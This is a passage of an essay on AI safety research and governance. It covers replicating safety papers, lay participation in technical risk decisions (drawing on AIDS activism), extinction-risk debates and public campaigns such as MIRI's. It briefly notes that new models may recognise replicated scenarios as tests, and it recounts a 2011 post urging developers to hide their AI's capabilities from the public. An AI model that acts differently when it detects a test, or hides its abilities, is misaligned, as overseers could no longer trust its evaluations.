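Ngo advises people without a mentor to choose research that gives them quick feedback, and recommends repeating published experiments as a way to learn. A beginner who does this can compare her result with the original. If she gets 12% and the paper reports 60%, she knows somebody has made a mistake, and looking for it will teach her something even if the mistake is hers.

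The field could use help checking its published results. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a student described a paper with more than 100 upvotes on LessWrong that turned out to be "mostly false" because its good statistics depended on one very specific way of testing. The student wouldn't name the paper, so nobody else can check the claim. In January 2026, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* set out a plan for a team to do such checks systematically.

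The team would rebuild each experiment from scratch, following the paper as written, and check whether they got the same numbers. They would then try the experiment on other models, apply statistical tests, check that the authors had compared their method with a fair alternative, and look in the code for limitations that the paper left out. They would favour papers that had shaped opinion, that other research relied on, or that looked fragile, and would also consider the cost of a replication and how recent the paper was. According to the plan, most papers would probably pass with at most a couple of minor faults. A failed replication may be the replicator's fault, so the team would consult the authors and publish their reply if they disagreed.

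One reader doubted that the field needed this, since people already examine any result that becomes important enough, and asked for a case where an early replication would have saved real effort. The best example anyone gave was a paper by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Its authors had later admitted that parts of their write-up were misleading. Another reader suspected that the big AI companies already repeat the experiments that matter to them. If they do, they don't publish the results, so outsiders still rely on the original papers.

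By the summer of 2026, a group called Second Look Research was running a fellowship for replications. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group proposes repeating old experiments whenever a company releases a new model. A competent undergraduate could run several of them overnight, for up to about $5,000 per paper. Experienced researchers rarely do this because a rerun seldom leads to a publication. Some experiments become less reliable over time, because a new model may have been trained on the original paper and recognise the scenario as a test.

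AI has already taken over much of the labour. Once Second Look Research has replicated a paper, testing a new model takes one command, or at most one request to Claude. The undergraduate's job is mostly to notice when a result looks wrong and to explain what it means, and the group found over the summer that writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering. Beginners may find this work hard. MATS's interviewees said that junior engineers often accept AI output uncritically, while senior ones see when it is badly designed. Second Look Research therefore plans to have a more experienced member read everything before it goes out. Commenting on a short write-up still takes a mentor's time, but much less than supervising a four-month original project.

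## The case for broad public participation

Most people will never do AI safety research, but many want some control over the risks AI companies take. Political scientists and sociologists have argued for decades about how much say ordinary people should have over technical dangers such as nuclear power, toxic waste and untested drugs. Those arguments are about lay participants, so they could be right even if Yudkowsky was right about dabblers in research.

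### Three reasons to involve the public

Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for public participation in articles published in 1989 and 1990. People have a right to a say over risks that others impose on them, they know things that experts miss, and they are more likely to trust a decision they took part in. Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, give the usual names for these reasons: normative, substantive and instrumental.

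Suppose a town council wants to build a waste incinerator. The residents will breathe the smoke, so they have a right to object. They also know which road the children take to school, a detail that a consultant's traffic plan may leave out. And if the council ignores them, they may hold up the project in court for years.

The three reasons don't always support the same kind of participation. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues point out in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance* that each reason implies including different people and leaves different things open to change.

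| Reason | Whom to invite | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| A right to a say | Everyone with a stake | Anything, at every stage |
| Missing knowledge | People who know something extra | Anything their knowledge bears on, including the goal |
| Trust | People who could block the decision or must carry it out | The details, but not the goal |

An existential catastrophe would harm everyone, so everyone alive has a right to a say over it. But an AI company that mainly wants trust could invite a few legislators and campaign groups and ask them how it should publish its safety tests, without ever asking whether it should build the system.

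Officials tend to think like that company. Wesselink and colleagues drew on 43 interviews with environmental professionals in 11 European countries. Most of the professionals either wanted participation because it made decisions easier to carry out or arranged it only because the law required it. An earlier survey of English highway authorities found hardly any mention of the public having a right to a say.

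Webler and Tuler note that opponents of participation can argue on the same three grounds. Fiorino had already argued in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that the American participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s had mainly helped organised interest groups and had replaced discussion with lawsuits. He also cited studies of disputes over a nuclear power station and an airport runway, in which people trusted whichever experts supported their side. He still wanted more participation, but called it risky to give "citizens as amateurs" a greater role in policy.

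Ordinary people may also have good reasons to judge risk differently from experts. Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* describes the usual view that experts count harms, while the public also considers whether people chose the risk, whether the authorities have earned trust and what will happen to future generations. Margolis disputes this explanation, according to Krimsky's (1997) review of his book. He thinks people often notice a technology's dangers without noticing what they would lose by avoiding it. If he is right, the public will sometimes demand too much caution. That seems less likely with AI than with buried nuclear waste, because anyone who uses a chatbot every day can see some of the benefits.

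### AIDS patients who learned the science

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how, in the 1980s and 1990s, American AIDS activists changed the way researchers tested drugs.

At first, AIDS activists mostly wanted faster access to drugs. They set up "buyers' clubs" that imported unproven treatments, and pressed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve new drugs sooner. By the late 1980s they had realised that faster approval was little use when there were so few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, had already warned readers that relying only on official institutions for information was "a form of group suicide".

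Protest got the officials' attention. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 and at the NIH's in 1990. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) recounts a smaller protest in which members of the group ACT UP poured fake blood outside Harvard Medical School and handed students a mock course outline. One topic was whether the pursuit of "elegant science" was destroying the activists' community.

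But officials couldn't learn how to redesign a trial from protests with fake blood, so some activists set out to learn the science. They usually started with one trial that patients had been asked to join, and worked backwards to how the drug acted, how the virus reproduced and which committees made the decisions. They went to conferences and asked sympathetic scientists for help. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. His list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers on a single drug, about a foot high, and didn't understand a word. After about ten readings she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing.

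They then objected to researchers turning away people who had taken certain other treatments. The researchers wanted "clean" data from similar patients who took nothing except the drugs under test. Terry Sutton was trying to avoid going blind from an infection common in people with AIDS. One trial excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off all treatment so he would still qualify for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials, or secretly took extra drugs once they were in.

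Secret treatment can spoil a trial. Suppose a drug cuts the chance of an infection from 40% to 20%. If 30% of the comparison group secretly get the drug elsewhere, that group's infection rate falls to 34%, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. The researchers would need roughly twice as many patients to detect the smaller difference reliably. Strict rules that lead patients to cheat can therefore produce worse data than looser rules that patients will follow.

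Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and authority on clinical trials, had made this argument before the activists did. In 1983 he distinguished between "fastidious" trials, which try to remove every complication, and "pragmatic" trials, which include the kinds of patients that doctors actually treat. James came across the distinction in a book by a medical ethicist and explained it in his newsletter. Activists could then quote one group of experts against another, and some biostatisticians supported them. The activists won broader entry rules, more varied groups of patients and permission for participants to take other medicines. They also helped widen the official definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women.

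Leading scientists acknowledged what the activists had learned. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute responsible for the trials, said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about but others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and sat on FDA advisory panels and hospital review boards. Fauci involved them partly to learn how patients would react to his programmes.

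Participation also caused problems. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and it wasn't clear whom they spoke for. One activist said later that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. As the leaders became experts, they grew apart from other members, some of whom thought the leaders had been won over by the prestige of science. This contributed to splits in several cities. Many leaders also came to put more faith in strict trials. No cure had arrived, people disagreed about how much the existing drugs helped, and some activists who had attacked the demand for clean data now wanted more of that data.

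Other patients' groups took up similar tactics without having studied as much. In 1992, the organisers of a scientific conference on Lyme disease reinstated several talks they had rejected, after support groups demanded them. One member of the programme committee complained that nobody had consulted him and that "nonscience" didn't belong at a scientific meeting. The groups had used pressure to overrule a technical judgement, whether or not the talks were any good.

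The leading AIDS activists began as lay participants but gained expertise. They had time, they trained themselves, and researchers corrected them, so in AI safety they would count as newcomers rather than dabblers. Their early mistakes also did little damage, because Harrington gave his bad talk to a room full of virologists. But most people can't spend years learning virology or machine learning, so if the right to a say depended on that, very few people would have it.

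The activists also had an advantage that the public lacks with AI, because researchers couldn't run a trial unless patients enrolled and followed the rules. An AI company can train a model without asking anyone's permission, so the public has to rely on votes, lawsuits and what it buys.

### Who can join the technical discussion?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) proposed an answer in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They agreed with colleagues who had shown that people without degrees can know important things, but worried that nobody had said where participation in technical questions should stop.

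They distinguished two kinds of expertise. Someone with *contributory expertise* knows enough to contribute to a field. Someone with *interactional expertise* knows enough to hold a serious conversation with the people who do, but couldn't do their work. Neither requires a qualification. One of their examples is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster landed on the hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed, which mattered for predicting contamination, so they had contributory expertise. But they couldn't get government scientists to listen, and the two sides couldn't talk on equal terms.

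The AIDS activists learned to hold that conversation. They could also contribute something the researchers lacked, because they knew why patients broke the rules.

A journalist who has covered AI for ten years may have interactional expertise in AI safety. She can ask a researcher whether a model could tell it was being tested, even if she couldn't design a better test. A dabbler may have a similar vocabulary and think it qualifies him to do the research.

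Collins and Evans wanted to limit only the technical part of a decision to people with relevant expertise. In the political part, experts would have the same rights as everybody else. Figures from the philosopher Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) illustrate the difference. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the real risk at about one in 100. Estimating that risk required engineers, but people without their expertise could also judge whether it was acceptable for a shuttle carrying seven people.

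Price, a philosopher, suggests that the risk of an AI wiping out humanity should certainly be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million. People don't need a philosophy degree to disagree with him about how much risk is acceptable.

Even perfect technical knowledge wouldn't settle such a choice, because people who agree on the facts can still want different things. Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a certain AI today had a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that another year of safety work would cut this to 1%. Waiting would then save 80 million lives on average. Suppose they also agreed that the AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year from disease, so a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. By expected deaths alone, waiting is better. But a man with six months to live might want the AI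 released now, while his granddaughter might prefer to wait. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than eight billion separate deaths would want to wait even if the disease figure were 100 million.

In practice, the technical and political parts are harder to separate. Brian Wynne, the sociologist who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, objected that experts often decide what the question is before anyone else takes part. Whether Terry Sutton could get a drug that might save his sight depended on the answer to a question that sounds technical: which patients will give the cleanest data? Fiorino describes a proposal by Harvey Brooks, who for this reason thought experts and generalists should keep talking to each other throughout a dispute. Brooks suggested something like a jury, whose members would have time to study the issue, access to experts and protection from lobbyists.

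A jury couldn't consider every technical question. Fiorino's survey includes Robert Reich's suggestion to reserve public deliberation for decisions that are closely tied to social values or likely to have important effects on future generations, and a decision to risk human extinction meets both criteria.

### A say over extinction

The people who study existential risk are a small and unusual group. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on the subject, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that it was dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, and that the far future matters most. On this approach, a catastrophe is terrible largely because it would prevent an enormous and wonderful future. Most people have never endorsed these views. Cremer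 and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of the risks from this ethics, and decisions about the risks to be much more democratic.

One reply is Scott Alexander's 2022 argument that people don't need an unusual philosophy to want to prevent a disaster that might kill everyone within a few decades, since it could kill them and their children. This is a good reason to study such disasters, but it doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp's question about who should decide, because people's philosophy still affects which risks they would accept. Someone who expects trillions of happy future people might accept a dangerous technology now if it made that future more likely, while most people alive today might refuse.

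Another reply is that democracy could make matters worse. Future generations can't vote, and voters might prefer cheap goods today to a lower risk in 50 years. But AI companies don't answer to future generations either, and their investors want returns much sooner than that.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that defining AI safety mainly as the prevention of extinction has three drawbacks. It may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons. It may mislead the public into thinking that safety means nothing else. And people who don't believe in the extinction risk may come to resist safety measures in general.

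Their evidence is a review of 383 papers, which they selected from 2,783. To find these, they searched two large databases, up to 1 November 2023, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. Besides everyday work on noisy data, they found papers on deliberate attacks, on how a system can explore without doing damage, on the lack of monitoring, and on systems that behave in undesirable ways. They see much of this as a continuation of older safety engineering, such as the work that made aircraft reliable.

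Searching for "robust" was bound to turn up many papers about robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tried to limit this by dropping papers that didn't cite a clear need for safe AI as a motive. The review does show that many people outside the existential-risk community work on problems they call safety. It didn't measure whether talk about extinction had kept anyone out of the field or led anyone to oppose a safety law, so the three drawbacks are still plausible guesses.

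A wider definition of AI safety brings in more people, but it could also make neglect harder to see. If a company counts its work on blurry photographs as safety research, its safety budget may look large even if nobody there is studying how to keep control of a very capable system.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) makes a more practical case for participation. It came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The paper argues that no system is safe in the abstract, because the acceptable level of harm differs between, say, a school and a hospital. Existing lists of AI harms probably overrepresent developers' views, and they are too general to cover what matters in particular communities. The people whom a failure would hurt most are often the ones who point it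 out, yet they have no part in developing the system. People discussing safety also tend to focus on a system's users and forget the others it affects.

They illustrate the last point with cars. A safety standard can protect only the driver, or it can also protect pedestrians. Drivers may like a large, heavy vehicle, but it puts everyone else on the road in more danger. Similarly, an AI company hears most from its customers, such as a hospital that buys transcription software, and less from people who aren't customers, such as a patient whose record contains a treatment the software invented.

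These reasons are strongest for harms that people have already experienced. A patient can report a false record, but nobody has lost control to a superhuman AI, so lay people have little special knowledge to offer about it. François and colleagues mostly dealt with existing problems and left highly capable attackers and broader effects on society for later work. For existential risk, the case for participation has to rest mainly on people's right to a say.

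Supporters of broad participation also treat openness, including publishing model weights, as a way to make safety more democratic. Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine a model, but it doesn't let the public make decisions about it collectively, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. People who want a democratic say over a dangerous model may therefore have good reason to oppose publishing its weights.

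### From rare skill to a public campaign

MIRI once looked for a few exceptional people to design a safe AI. By January 2024, it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) was part of this effort. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who had argued with Yudkowsky for years, divides the book's case into five premises. According to the review, the book defends three at length: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that would do so as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. It hardly defends the other two: that nobody can soon build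 a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

The reviewer agreed with about half of this and found the book maddening, but still thought that a democratic society shouldn't let companies try to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide ban. Governments would track every data centre to enforce it, much as they try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky also thinks a ban would be more popular than milder proposals. He finds it absurd to warn people that AI may end life on Earth and then ask companies for voluntary audits. The reviewer didn't know whether he was right about public opinion.

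In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

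The two conditions fit Collins and Evans's division quite well. Scientists judge whether a superintelligence would be safe, and the public decides whether it wants one. Both would have to say yes, so the public could refuse a world run by machines even if scientists had proved the superintelligence safe.

Broad public participation is compatible with the argument against dabblers. Yudkowsky had told most people not to attempt the design, and he now thinks nobody should. People who couldn't design an AI can still object to one when experts disagree about its safety. If anything, the argument from difficulty gives the public a reason to get involved, since it implies professionals can't be relied on to make the technology safe either.

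But the campaign asks the public to judge something difficult. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the head of an AI company can all sound convincing, so a reader with no technical training can't easily tell whom to believe, just as Mr. Topaz couldn't easily tell whom to hire. Fiorino's example of the runway suggests that many readers will choose whichever expert they already agree with.

Price argues that we can decide whether to take AI risk seriously without working out which experts are right. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophe is far worse than wrongly preparing for one, so people who want to set the risk aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to take it seriously. Price thinks the disagreement among prominent experts is enough reason to take it seriously. He admits that this reasoning could justify prohibiting almost anything if a tiny chance of disaster were enough, but says the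 chances experts give for AI are far from tiny. His principle is a good reason to investigate the risk and demand safeguards, but it can't show by itself that a worldwide ban is the right safeguard, because a ban has serious downsides too.

### Where the two arguments conflict

For the most part, the two arguments are about different activities.

| | Against dabblers | For public participation |
|---|---|---|
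| Activity | Designing AI systems, or safety methods that others will rely on | Deciding which risks to accept and who must answer for them |
| Main claim | Untrained people can't see the flaws in their own designs | People should have a say over risks that others impose on them |
| What someone needs | Training, time and feedback | A stake in the outcome, and honest information |
| Typical mistake | A flawed method that somebody trusts | A bad law, or no law |
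| Usual remedy | Other people attack the design before anyone uses it | Amendment, a court case or the next election |

The public's right to a say can conflict with the need for effective policy when people demand a technical measure that won't work. A ban that depends on tracking data centres would work only as long as a dangerous AI needs a large data centre. If better methods let people train one on a few hundred chips in a warehouse, inspectors could check every registered site and miss it. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold has a similar weakness. Campaigners can't be expected to notice such problems, and slogans are too short to explain them.

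The AIDS activists dealt with this problem by finding biostatisticians who shared their aims, and by learning enough to argue with the others. A campaign on AI can do the same. It can also leave more of the detail to specialists by demanding a maximum level of risk, and an independent body to check that it is met, instead of a particular limit on computing. The public would still set the goal. The specialists might weaken that goal when they work out the details, so campaigners would need some people with interactional expertise to watch the specialists.

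Campaigners' conduct can also discredit a cause, especially in a fragile field. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. According to Stop AI, one of its members had assaulted another who refused him access to the group's money, and the attacker's statements had made the victim fear that he might attack people at AI companies. The group said that it had expelled him and warned the police, and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

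That was probably the best response available, and it may have prevented something worse, but it couldn't stop people from associating opposition to AI with violence. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since a thousand peaceful protesters can't cancel out one who frightens people. But the danger came from a willingness to use violence, which people with doctorates in machine learning can have too. Campaigners don't have to be quiet, either. The AIDS activists chained themselves up and poured fake blood, and some of them were voting on research committees within a few years. This seems to have worked because they also had something specific and sensible to say once the officials let them in.

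The reverse problem arises when people use the difficulty of AI as a reason to reserve a choice about values for themselves. *Self-improving AGI*, a 2011 post by a LessWrong user, argued that the public would never consent to an AI that could improve itself, and that developers should eventually proceed without asking. It advised them to say they were building something roughly as intelligent as a person, and to leave out the rest. Its main reason was that most people aren't rational enough to decide, since about 40% of Americans believed in creationism. The writer had a background in psychology and could "hardly code a website", so the post can't have been treating technical skill as the requirement for having a say.

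Other users gave good practical reasons against secrecy. When fewer people read a program, they find fewer of its mistakes. If three secret teams each discover that a different approach is dangerous, none of them can warn the others. A team that lies about its aims will lose people's trust when somebody finds out. Public opposition might slow careless developers, which would help even if much of it was ill-informed. But one user argued for keeping the code itself secret, because otherwise people who didn't understand it could build their own versions.

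The writer's claim about rationality is also irrelevant, because someone can hold foolish beliefs about the age of the Earth and still have a right to refuse a gamble with their life. Doctors ask patients for consent to surgery without testing them on evolution. They explain the operation and its risks as well as they can, and the patient decides. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, Martin Delaney, another AIDS activist, likewise wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks of experimental drugs were worth taking. But a patient who takes an experimental drug mostly risks his own life, while an AI developer risks everyone's. So Delaney's principle doesn't entitle the developer to go ahead, and it gives everyone else a reason to ask for a vote.

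People can't take part in a decision they don't know is being made. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a more recent post, expects that if a company built an AI as good as the best humans at every mental task, by default only its leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know about it for some months. Its guess is that companies already take about three to nine months to announce a new ability. A company has good reasons to keep its weights and training methods secret, but it could still tell the public that such a system exists, what it can do and how it behaved in safety tests.
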